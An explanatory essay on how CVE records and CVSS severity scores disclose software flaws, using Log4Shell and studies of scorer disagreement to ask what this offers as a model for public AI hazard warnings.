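# Severity Scores Without Exploit Details: Software Vulnerability Disclosure as a Model for AI Hazard Warnings

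## What do a CVE record and a severity score tell the public, and what do they leave out?

Vulnerability disclosure means telling people about security flaws in software so that they can protect themselves. Most public notices rely on two standards. A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228, is the public catalogue number of one flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a few rated properties of a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. An administrator can tell from a CVE identifier and a score of 9.8 which flaw to look up and that it is severe, but not how to exploit it.

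A warning about a danger like this has to convey how serious the danger is, or nobody will act on it, but the most convincing proof is a demonstration, which also teaches attackers. AI developers face the same problem with AI hazard warnings, which are public statements that an AI model has a dangerous capability, a weak safeguard or a record of harmful behaviour. Each developer bases these warnings on its own tests and writes them in its own terms. There is no shared catalogue or commonly used scale, so a reader cannot tell whether one company's "high" is worse than another's "critical".

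A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can use to make the software do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is working code, or a set of steps, that uses a vulnerability. A proof of concept is an exploit that only shows the flaw is real. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and the public later, normally once a patch exists. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards.

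### Attention hazard

A notice can cause harm even if it leaves out the exploit. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the harms that true information can do, partly by the form in which it is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. For example, the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public.

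Bostrom's argument for this last category is that an adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm to find the ones that will work, and anyone who points out the promising ones does part of that search for him. So the better defenders become at focusing on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

A severity score shows which flaws are most serious without explaining how to exploit them. Defenders sort flaws by score to decide what to patch first, and attackers can sort the same list. Secrecy can also draw attention, since an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may infer that it is worth having. This concern applies to a score-only notice, meaning a public notice that gives an identifier, a severity rating and little or nothing about the method, because an attacker can see both that a flaw scores 10 out of 10 and that the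 explanation is missing. Bostrom's paper catalogues the ways information can cause harm but expressly leaves aside how common or serious they are, so it supports the claim that a bare score *can* add risk but gives no estimate of how much.

### Why the list exists

The CVE list began as a solution to a clerical problem. In the late 1990s every security tool kept its own list of flaws under its own names, and MITRE, a non-profit company that gives technical support to the US government, could not match up the output of its different tools. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, gave the example of a flaw found in 1991 in a file-sharing system called NFS. One database labelled it "nfs-guess", a scanner listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check", and an official advisory bundled it with other flaws under the title "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches".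 Nobody could tell how many flaws NFS had in total. One scanner had 13 probes for NFS, all of which cited the same 6 advisories, while one database returned 20 entries and another returned 4.

*A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, by Martin, Christey and Baker, lists the names that a dozen organisations used in 1998 for a single flaw in a web phone-book program. No two were the same, and one mailing list had filed it as "fun and games for the whole family".

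A shared list is useful partly because it reduces the number of mappings needed between databases. Translating directly between every pair of *n* databases takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mappings, so twelve organisations would need 66. If each organisation maps its entries to one common list instead, twelve mappings are enough. Translating through the common list loses some precision, but Mann and Christey accepted that loss because nobody was maintaining the pairwise mappings anyway.

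They also kept each entry as minimal as they could, requiring only a unique name and a description long enough to distinguish it from other entries. Each further attribute would have given rival companies something else to disagree about. MITRE had already given up, for the time being, on recording exactly which operating systems each flaw affected, even though that was about as innocuous as an attribute could be. One description in Mann and Christey's sample list is just "NFS pcnfsd". The design did not include severity. The list opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*.

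### Who assigns a number, and what a record must contain

MITRE has long shared the job of assigning CVE numbers with other organizations. MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* reports more than 400 CVE Numbering Authorities from 40 countries. Many are software makers that number the flaws in their own products, and others are research groups, bug-bounty firms and national response teams. They work under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026.

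The authority with the most fitting remit, often the product's maker, has the right of first refusal on numbering a flaw. If the flaw is already public and the authority declines to number it or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme decides whether the flaw is real and can direct someone else to assign the number. This matters because a maker has an interest in keeping its flaws unnumbered. An authority should assign a number when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its remit and the flaw is public or soon will be. It cannot keep a number secret indefinitely and has to reject the number if nobody discloses the flaw.

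A published record must contain at least:

- one product that the flaw affects or may affect
- the type or cause of the flaw (an authority that cannot yet determine it may say so, and must add it later)
- a prose description in English
- a link to at least one public source other than the record itself

A CVE record must state the cause of the flaw, but a severity score is optional. The required part of a record is therefore closer to the opposite of a warning that gives severity without details.

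The rules also do not limit technical detail. A record should name components, functions or even single commands when that is needed to distinguish the flaw from similar ones. Whether a detail would help an attacker is not a criterion. The closest thing to a limit is a ban on content irrelevant to identifying and describing the flaw, such as inappropriate language and advertising. The CVE Program imposes no disclosure policy of its own. It mentions an embargo while the maker prepares a fix as a common practice, but authorities should assign CVE numbers whether or not a fix exists. A record is not allowed to be the only first disclosure of a flaw, so there is always another public page about it, which may give much more detail.

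Many people read CVE records in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where the US standards institute, NIST, adds information to them. A new record typically appears there within an hour of publication. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, analysts then label its links, assign the flaw to a standard category of weakness, add CVSS ratings if the record has none, and attach a machine-readable statement of the affected products so that an organisation's software can check its inventory for them. The analysts use only public material. Since April 2026 they have added this information only to records that meet certain priority criteria, and NIST (2026) attributed the change to the surge in submissions.

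### The record for Log4Shell

Log4Shell is the nickname of a vulnerability in Log4j, a free component from the Apache Software Foundation that many Java programs use to write logs. The CVE Program's record of it, *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021), contains far more than the minimum.

| Part of the record | What it contains | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
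|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and dates | CVE-2021-44228, reserved 26 November 2021, published 10 December 2021 | Ties together alerts, scans and advisories | Almost none |
| Affected versions | Log4j2 from 2.0-beta9, with the versions that fix it | Shows which copies to update | Shows which copies are still open |
| Description | The feature at fault, what an attacker must control, and the result | Allows a check on whether a given system is exposed | A strong lead for a skilled reader |
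| Weakness types | Three standard categories | Helps developers look for similar mistakes | Narrows the search |
| Apache's rating | The word "critical" | Priority | Marks the flaw as worth the effort |
| Rating from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 10.0, with the vector string behind it | Priority, with reasons in coded form | Shows that the attack works over a network, with no login and no action by a victim |
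| Exploitation status, also from CISA | Attacks under way, open to automation, total technical impact | The best reason to act today | Confirms that the flaw works in practice |
| Links | More than fifty | Patches and makers' advisories | Some lead to exploits |
| Credit | Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team | None | None |

The fourteen days between the reservation of the CVE number and its publication look like coordinated disclosure, with Apache working on a fix before the number became public. But on 10 December, the day the record was published, CISA added Log4Shell to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use.

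The description is the part of a CVE record least like an abstract warning. It is only a few sentences long and contains no exploit, but it identifies the mechanism, which makes it an idea hazard as well as an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms. Even the vector string, a short code listing the ratings that determine the score, reveals useful information. An attacker choosing between two flaws could use it to see which one requires a password.

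The record also links to outside pages. More than a dozen of these links go to a single public archive, where several pages are titled as attack code. NIST's *CVE-2021-44228* page labels its links, which makes such material easy to find. One link, to a social-media post, is tagged "Exploit" (and now also "Broken Link"). The record's own text omits the exploit, but its links lead readers to it. Defenders can use those pages to test whether their own systems are vulnerable, and people in the field have long disagreed about whether this benefit justifies making exploits easier to find.

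The record lists one product from one supplier, although many other companies' software contains Log4j. A Cisco, Oracle or Siemens customer has to follow the links to learn which of those companies' products are among them. The record also leaves out how many machines are exposed and how likely an attack on any particular organisation is. It gives the component ratings behind CISA's score of ten out of ten, but no reasons for them. It is also inconsistent about version 2.15.0, which the prose description includes among the affected versions and the structured list marks as unaffected.

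The Log4Shell record contains more than the rules require, so it should not be taken as representative of CVE records. An entry with one product, one category of weakness, a one-line summary and a single link would satisfy the same rules, but a reader would learn much less from it about the danger or the method of attack.

### Naming, rating and describing

Naming, rating and describing a flaw are separate jobs that are easy to confuse. A name lets people be sure they are discussing the same flaw, a rating conveys how bad it could be, and a description explains what is wrong, in anything from a phrase to a full exploit. For Log4Shell, Apache named the flaw and wrote the short description, Apache and CISA each supplied a rating, and dozens of companies and individuals wrote the long descriptions on their own sites. The CVE Program has a formal role for outsiders like CISA. Its *Terminology*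 calls them Authorized Data Publishers, organisations with permission to add information, such as risk scores, to a record that someone else has published.

Keeping a vulnerability's name separate from other information about it has served software well, because the name is still useful when nobody has rated the severity. One early supporter of CVE lobbied MITRE for it because the lack of identifiers was costing his start-up time and money. In a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he counts the list's simplicity among its strengths and argues that people often mistake the NVD's later troubles for problems with CVE itself.

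A severity score rates how bad the effects could be if someone used the flaw, while risk also depends on how likely the harm is in a given setting. NIST's *CVE FAQs* state that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". For example, a flaw rated 6 on an organisation's only public server may be more urgent than a flaw rated 10 in a program it does not run, which poses no risk to it.

In principle, an AI developer could publish a name and severity rating for a hazard without describing it. CVE is an imperfect precedent for this because its rules require every record to have some description and a public source. Ratings also depend partly on descriptions. When NVD analysts and a product's maker rate the same flaw differently, NIST says the usual reason is that public information was too vague or missing when the analysts rated it.

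## How is a CVSS score calculated?

An analyst scores a flaw by answering a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, and a published method turns the answers into a number between 0 and 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US-based non-profit organisation, has run the system since 2005. A committee of volunteers called the CVSS Special Interest Group maintains it. CISA's score for Log4Shell uses version 3.1, released in 2019. Version 4.0 came out in 2023 and works quite differently.

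### The version 3.1 base score

The base score covers only the properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and across organisations. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* lists eight of these properties, called metrics, and gives a weight to each possible value of every metric except scope.

| Metric | Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
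| Attack complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, Low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes), High 0.27 (0.50 if scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | Must someone else do something? | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Can the damage cross a security boundary? | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
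| Confidentiality (C) | How much information can leak? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far can the attacker alter data? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far can the attacker put the component out of action? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

"Adjacent" means the attacker must be on the same local network or within Bluetooth range. "Local" covers an attacker at the keyboard and one who tricks a user into opening a malicious document. Scope changes when, for example, code confined to a sandbox can damage the computer outside it.

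The three kinds of damage combine into an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

One total loss gives an ISS of 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91, so each further loss adds less than the one before. The next step depends on scope:

- Scope unchanged: Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Scope changed: Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

The other four metrics multiply together:

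Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of Impact and Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if scope changes. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0. Anything above 10 becomes 10, and the result always rounds up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. FIRST recommends doing the rounding in whole numbers because small floating-point errors can change the score. In JavaScript, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, which a naive program would round up to 0.4.

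Each score also has a severity rating in words. Critical starts at 9.0, High at 7.0, Medium at 4.0 and Low at 0.1, while a flaw that scores 0 is rated None.

### Log4Shell, step by step

The vector string for Log4Shell gives the version number and then the eight answers, abbreviated and separated by slashes. The first four are AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, meaning that an attacker can attack over a network at will, without a login or any help from a victim. The other four are S:C, for a change of scope, and an H for each of the three kinds of damage. Together, these four mean total loss beyond the component itself.

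1. ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915
2. Impact = 7.52 × 0.886 − 3.25 × 0.895¹⁵ = 6.05
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
4. Base score = 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89) = 10.73, which the cap reduces to 10.0

With scope unchanged, Impact becomes 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87. Adding 3.89 gives 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. The change of scope added almost a full point before the cap, but the cap removed most of that increase.

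A flaw with the same total losses and unchanged scope scores lower if the attack is local and a user has to open a file. Exploitability falls to 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835. The total is 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8, so the flaw is rated High instead of Critical.

Changing one thing at a time in the 9.8 vector shows which answers matter most:

| Change to the 9.8 vector | New score |
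|---|---|
| One of the three losses falls from High to None | 9.1 |
| The attacker needs an ordinary user account | 8.8 |
| A victim has to do something | 8.8 |
| The attack is local | 8.4 |
| Success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | 8.1 |
| Two of the three losses fall from High to None | 7.5 |
| The attacker needs administrator rights | 7.2 |
| The attacker has to touch the device | 6.8 |

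### Shared scores and vector strings

The eight metrics allow 2,592 combinations but only 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0, so very different flaws can get the same score. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) counted the combinations on 73,446 flaws in the NVD. The most common was the 9.8 vector, with 9,979 flaws. The fourth and fifth most common are both local attacks that score 7.8, but the fourth needs an ordinary account and no user's help (4,378 flaws), while the fifth needs a user's help and no account (3,978 flaws).

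A flaw that requires the attacker to have an ordinary account gets the same score as an otherwise identical flaw that requires a user's help, because "Low" privileges and "Required" interaction both have a weight of 0.62, and "None" is 0.85 for both metrics. The difference matters to administrators, since the first flaw is most serious on a server that many people share, while the second threatens any office laptop. Similarly, a network flaw that exposes all the confidential data on a system and one that only takes it offline both score 7.5 if the attacker needs no account and no help from a user.

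The committee has long known about this. CVSS SIG's *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* lists "many-to-one scoring issues" among the problems that a group of statisticians reviewed for an earlier version. The remedy is the vector string, which FIRST's terms of use require anyone publishing a score to include.

The string helps attackers choose which flaws to target, but it does not show where in the code a flaw is or what input would trigger it. Because there are only 2,592 possible combinations, the string holds at most a little over 11 bits of information, less than three random letters and far too little to describe an exploit.

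The base score is the same whether the exploit method is secret or public, because FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw. Only the optional "temporal" metrics account for publicity, and their effect is small. If nobody had written an exploit for Log4Shell, the analyst would multiply its base score of 10.0 by 0.91 and get 9.1.

One of these optional metrics, report confidence, lowers the score by up to 8% when the public has little reliable information about a flaw. FIRST reasons that a confirmed flaw is more urgent and that published details also help attackers. A score-only notice could therefore receive a lower temporal score than a detailed notice about the same flaw. Version 4.0 dropped this metric.

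### Can anyone multiply "Low" by "Required"?

FIRST describes how the formula was developed, but not why an adjacent attack has a value of 0.62 or why one term has an exponent of 15. Committee members rated a set of real vulnerabilities and sorted them into severity levels, and the consultancy Deloitte & Touche adjusted the formula until its scores roughly matched the committee's ratings. No formula matched completely, so the committee accepted errors of up to 0.5 points. A flaw that its members considered High may score from 6.6 to 9.3, a range that includes parts of Medium and Critical.

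Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute criticised this procedure in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) and again in a 2021 article. Their objection, as Mell and colleagues summarise it, is that the answers are ordered categories, not quantities. Everyone can agree that a network attack is worse than a local one, but nobody has measured by how much, so when the formula assigns 0.85 to one answer and 0.55 to another, no evidence supports the size of the gap. The formula also fixes the relative weight of unrelated things, such as how hard an attack is and how much information leaks, which the critics compared to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6".

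Mell and colleagues tested whether the formula at least reproduces the opinions of the people who maintain it. They took the 66 most common vectors, which cover 90% of the flaws in their NVD data, and recruited twelve committee members. A program showed each member two vectors at a time and asked whether one was much less, less, equally, more or much more severe than the other. The researchers told the members to use their own judgment and ignore the official scores. The comparisons took each member three and a half hours on average. A voting procedure then merged the twelve rankings into one with 16 levels.

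The members had ranked the vectors without scoring them, so the researchers looked for the scores closest to the official ones that kept the ranking. These differed from the official scores by only 0.13 points on average. A second fit minimized the largest difference, which was 0.40 points. All but one of the 66 vectors fell in the right band. The exception had an official score of 6.8 (Medium), but the ranking implied 7.2 (High). This was an error of 0.2, and FIRST allows up to 0.5.

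These are good results for the formula, but the test favored it. The researchers compared the official scores with the nearest set that fitted the ranking, and many other sets would have fitted it too. The participants also maintain CVSS, so years of using its scores may have influenced them even though they were told to ignore those scores. The other 2,430 vectors with non-zero scores remain untested. More fundamentally, the study compares the formula with expert opinion, not with the damage that flaws do.

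The experts were also much less consistent individually than the merged ranking suggests. Any two experts disagreed, on average, on 22.5% of the pairs, and they put the two vectors in opposite orders on 14.4%. One expert repeated the whole exercise and contradicted their first attempt on 27.9% of pairs. The vectors' ratings were already filled in, so these figures exclude any disagreement between analysts about which ratings a real flaw deserves.

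Mell and colleagues largely concede the objection, agreeing that "such math is invalid in most cases". This is less surprising given that Spring was both a co-author of the study and one of its twelve experts. They argue that the arithmetic does no harm if people use the scores only to rank flaws, because the formula is then a black box that only has to produce the right ranking.

This defence seems right, but it does not support all the ways people may be tempted to use a decimal score. It allows an administrator to treat a 9.8 as worse than a 4.9, but it does not justify calling the first flaw twice as bad, or measuring progress by the average score of all the flaws on a network.

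### How version 4.0 replaced the formula

Version 4.0 starts from the ranking, as FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains. The new metrics allow about 15 million combinations, too many for volunteers to compare, so the committee used a few coarse distinctions to sort them into 270 groups called MacroVectors. For example, one distinction puts a flaw in its top level if an attacker can use it over a network, without an account and without any action by a victim. Flaws with only one or two of those advantages are in the middle level, unless the attack needs physical contact.

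Experts then compared the groups in pairs, and the committee used Elo, the chess rating system, to turn their judgments into scores. Each comparison counts as a match won by the group judged more severe. The difference in points between two groups predicts how often an expert would judge the higher-scoring one more severe.

To turn this ranking into scores, the committee had to set the boundaries between Critical, High and the lower bands. It asked its more than 30 members to mark them. Five did, and the committee averaged their marks. It then assigned each group one of the scores available in its band, giving the same score to groups with similar Elo points.

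A lookup table now supplies the score of the most severe vector in each group. The other vectors in the group score slightly lower, depending on how many steps they are below the most severe one. For example, changing integrity from High to Low is one step, and changing availability from High to None is two.

This resolves much of the objection to the arithmetic, because the broad order now comes from direct comparisons rather than from multiplying weights. The objection still applies to the last decimal, since counting steps treats every step within a metric as the same size. CERT/CC, the security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, avoids the problem in its own implementation of version 4.0 by giving severity words instead of numbers.

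Version 4.0 also replaced Scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems. It split attack complexity into two metrics, one for defences that the attacker must get around and one for circumstances that have to be right, such as winning a race between two processes. The resulting string is more informative, since its eleven base metrics allow 104,976 combinations and the split in attack complexity gives a skilled reader a hint about what kind of flaw it is.

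Two further groups of metrics let users adapt a score to their own circumstances. The threat group in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) has just one metric, exploit maturity, with three main values:

- Attacked: someone has reported attacks, or tools that make them easy exist.
- Proof of concept: exploit code is public, but there are no known attacks or easy tools.
- Unreported: none of these is known.

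If the user leaves the threat information blank, the calculation uses the worst case, so filling it in can only lower the score. FIRST gave threat information more influence than before because of complaints that too many base scores were high.

The environmental metrics let an organisation replace any base rating with one that fits its own network. The organisation can also rate how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter to it, and record whether an attack could injure people. *Worked Examples*, an unofficial tutorial, scores Log4Shell at 10.0 for an application that faces the internet, but suggests about 7.4 for one on an internal network with the vulnerable feature turned off. Part of that drop comes from setting exploit maturity to "proof of concept", which is incorrect under FIRST's definitions for a flaw already under attack. The lower score is therefore too low, though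 the adjustment for the network is legitimate.

Two scores of 7.4 may now be based on different information, so FIRST asks people to label each score with the metrics used. CVSS-B uses base metrics alone, CVSS-BT uses base and threat metrics, CVSS-BE uses base and environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE uses all three.

### Severity and risk

Like NIST, FIRST says that a base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. The score describes a flaw in general, assuming a reasonable worst case. FIRST considers a full CVSS-BTE score "much closer to 'Risk'", at least for organisations that keep the extra metrics up to date automatically.

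NVD analysts supply only the base metrics and leave the rest to users, so an organisation that copies its scores from the database always gets the worst case. CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* urges users to add the other metrics and offers a way to do so in stages.

Art Manion, a co-author of the Carnegie Mellon critique, thinks the misuse is serious enough to justify replacing CVSS. According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, the critique's complaint was that too many organisations treat the base score as the risk they face. Others blame the users. One practitioner replied to the critique in the mailing-list thread *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019) that relying on a single element of risk is a basic management error, not a fault in CVSS. Both views can be right, because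 FIRST has published the warning but a number out of ten is much easier to put in a policy. Data are needed to show whether high scores still identify the flaws that attackers use.

FIRST's "severity" is also broader than the word suggests, because it covers both how easy an attack is and how bad its effects would be. In version 3.1, ease of attack contributes up to 3.9 points when scope is unchanged. FIRST gives network attacks the highest weight because more people could carry them out, which is a rough judgment about likelihood. A flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a machine can therefore score as low as 6.0, a Medium, if exploiting it requires physical access, administrator rights, some action by the victim and conditions the attacker can't control.

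## Who scores vulnerabilities, and do they agree?

The CVSS formula always turns the same eight answers into the same score, so two people who score a flaw differently must have answered differently. Anyone may supply the answers, so the software's maker, the person who found the flaw, an outside consultant, CISA and the NVD's analysts can all score the same flaw. FIRST intends the score to be the same regardless of who the scorer is or whom they work for.

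### What scorers stand to gain

Many scorers have an interest in the result. A Critical rating can bring a software maker bad press and worry its customers, so the maker has a reason to pick the milder answer when two seem defensible. But it may also want a high score, because that gets customers to install the patch. People who find flaws nearly always benefit from higher scores, since severe flaws build their reputations and many companies pay larger rewards for them. NVD analysts have no product to protect or reward to collect, but they see only public material, and those who lack details and don't want to understate a danger tend to assume the worst.

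Other raters often disagree with the NVD's severity scores. In a 2015 survey by Holm and Afridi, 384 people rated flaws from the NVD, and 38% of their ratings fell in a different severity band from the NVD's, according to *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024). The survey used version 2 of CVSS and was not designed to compare software makers' scores with the NVD's, so it does not show how often the two differ now, or in which direction.

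Participants in such surveys gain nothing from a high or low score, so their answers show how much scorers disagree even when nobody has a motive to skew the result.

### Where 196 users disagreed

In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues recruited 196 people who used CVSS at work and had done so for 6.5 years on average. Each scored four real flaws, out of a set of eight, from short descriptions. The researchers focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope because experienced users had told them that these three metrics cause arguments, and because scoring them depends less on knowing the product than scoring the other metrics does.

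Two of the flaws involved cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run his code in a visitor's browser. The visitor has to follow a particular link in the reflected kind, while in the stored kind the code is already on the site.

| Flaw | Metric | How users answered | FIRST's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image handling in Google Chrome | Attack vector | About 70% network, 30% local | Network |
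| Document handling in Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | About 60% local, 40% network | Local |
| Missing certificate check in banking apps | Attack vector | About 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent | Network |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User interaction | 76% required | Required |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User interaction | 58% required | Required |
| Both scripting flaws | Scope | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | Changed |
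| Chrome, Acrobat and a database-query flaw in a Cisco product | Scope | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | Unchanged |

The distinctions can be fine. FIRST counts the Chrome flaw as a network attack and the Acrobat flaw as a local one, although in both cases the victim opens a malicious file that may well have come from the internet. They are scored differently because a browser fetches and opens the file itself, whereas Acrobat opens a file that another program has already received. The guidance for such cases is spread over several documents.

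Participants agreed least about Scope. They split about 60 to 40 on all five flaws, whichever answer was right, and the agreement coefficient stayed below 0.1, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." FIRST had good reason to drop the metric from version 4.0.

These disagreements can change a score a great deal or not at all. With FIRST's ratings for everything else, the Acrobat flaw scores 7.8 if the attack is rated local and the scope unchanged, 8.6 if local with scope changed, 8.8 if network with scope unchanged, and 9.6 if network with scope changed. One competent analyst could therefore rate it High and another Critical. The stored scripting flaw stays in the Medium band however analysts rate user interaction and scope. It scores 5.4 both for an analyst who follows FIRST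 on those two questions and for one who gets both wrong, so matching scores do not prove that two analysts agree.

The other two items were missing safeguards: a server that reveals its software version, and a cookie without a protective setting. Neither does damage by itself, so FIRST's rules give them a score of 0. Fewer than one participant in ten gave that score. One participant admitted choosing "physical" as the attack vector just to get a Low score, although the score is supposed to follow from the answers.

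Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed in with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% gave at least one of the repeated flaws a different severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to another band, 27 up and 24 down, which looks like noise and not a shift in opinion.

Both figures probably overstate the problem for flaws in general. The researchers chose metrics they expected to cause trouble, and half of the repeated ratings concerned the two missing safeguards, which arguably should not have a CVSS score at all. Scorers at work also tend to know the software better, and 55% of the participants said colleagues always or often review their scores. Still, the study included cross-site scripting and memory errors like the one in Acrobat, which are among the most common serious flaws.

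### Do education and experience help?

In this survey, people with more years of CVSS experience were no more accurate, and neither were those who rated their own knowledge more highly. Participants who used FIRST's documents while scoring were more accurate by about 0.4 standard deviations, but only a quarter do so, and about 30% had never read the documents. The typical assessment takes five minutes. FIRST's training courses had no visible effect, but only 11 people had taken the one for version 3.1, far too few to tell whether it works.

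An earlier experiment, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), compared 35 computer science students without security training, 19 students specialising in security, and 19 security professionals, who typically had six years in the field. None had scored flaws with CVSS version 3 before. After an introductory seminar, they had 90 minutes to rate 30 flaws on every metric except scope, using only their CVE descriptions. The researchers compared the participants' answers with those of the CVSS committee.

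The security students and the professionals were both 30% to 60% less likely to make an error than the untrained students. The professionals clearly did better than the security students on only one metric, user interaction. Each further year of experience seemed to reduce errors by about 20% on that metric and on privileges required. But that estimate comes from the 13 professionals who filled in a questionnaire about their background, and Wunder and colleagues found no similar effect in a much larger group.

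Even the trained groups made many mistakes. Between 30% and 60% of answers differed from the committee's, depending on the group and the metric. Most of these were only one step off, and the final scores were fairly close to the official ones. At least one student got all seven answers wrong for a flaw in a Windows fax program but reported being sure of them.

So basic security knowledge helps, but long experience adds surprisingly little. This makes sense if much of the disagreement is about conventions. For example, scorers have to look up whether FIRST counts opening a web page as user interaction, because they can't work it out from general expertise.

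### Inconsistencies inside one database

NVD scores are sometimes inconsistent, even though a single team assigns them using its own conventions. In *The Flaw Within*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues looked for contradictions among 124,034 NVD entries with version 3 scores. They used a language model to group entries whose descriptions meant the same thing, checked that details such as the attacker's required access also matched, and flagged any group with differing scores. They found 12,866 entries with inconsistent scores, about 10% of the total.

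Privileges required was the least consistent metric, differing in about half of the inconsistent groups, while scope was among the most consistent. This is nearly the reverse of the user survey, where answers on some metrics were close to random. The most likely explanation is that NVD analysts have settled on their own rules for scope. Such rules make scores consistent but not necessarily correct, and some survey participants complained that the NVD does not strictly follow FIRST's guidelines.

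The 10% figure also needs care because an entry counted in it can have a correct score. The researchers' lead example is a set of three flaws in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup product, which have the same one-sentence description but score 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. The researchers read the original write-ups and found that all three scores were right. Someone had apparently copied the first flaw's description into the other two records. The sorting method also makes mistakes, and was 79% accurate on a sample that the researchers had sorted by hand. Some of the 12,866 entries therefore have wrong scores, some have wrong or uninformative descriptions, and some may have nothing wrong with them.

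The backup product is an awkward precedent for score-only notices. All three scores were correct, but a reader with only the public sentence could not have known that and would reasonably have concluded that two were errors.

### Maintainers who refuse to score

Some maintainers don't give flaws a numerical score. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, and wrote in January 2025 that his project had given up on CVSS. Its security team knows the code but not how each installation uses it, so it rates flaws in words, from low to critical. Stenberg was also annoyed that CISA adds a score when a maintainer omits one. It had given 9.1 to a flaw that the curl team rated low. The developers of the Linux kernel, who have assigned their own CVE numbers since 2024, don't publish scores either. The kernel runs phones, servers and industrial machines, and they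 argue that only users can know how serious a flaw is on their own systems.

People usually defend CVSS by arguing that a flawed common language is better than none. Most participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues agreed that scores depend on who calculates them, yet about three quarters still found CVSS useful, often for explaining severity to customers. One called it a "veneer of objectivity" but also compared it to democracy, "the worst system available, except for all the other systems ever tried". Another liked the questions used to calculate the score but not the score itself.

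Stenberg's argument is strong as far as the base score goes, and FIRST would agree that users should adjust that score for their own systems. But when a project refuses to score its vulnerabilities, someone who knows the code less well scores them instead. Using words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem of comparison either, since nothing ensures that curl and other projects mean the same thing by "high".

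### Who pays, and who keeps up?

The system also depends on a few institutions. In April 2025 the US government nearly ended the funding that lets MITRE run the CVE list. O'Flaherty (2026) recalls in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* that a last-minute reprieve kept it going, but that many experts said the episode showed a single point of failure.

Lawmakers and officials have since tried to make the programme more stable. An amendment planned for the 2027 US defence bill would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, however, officials were warning against rules that could limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). In September CISA published a plan covering governance, participation, data infrastructure and the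 content of records. Outside experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released baseline figures for measuring improvement (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

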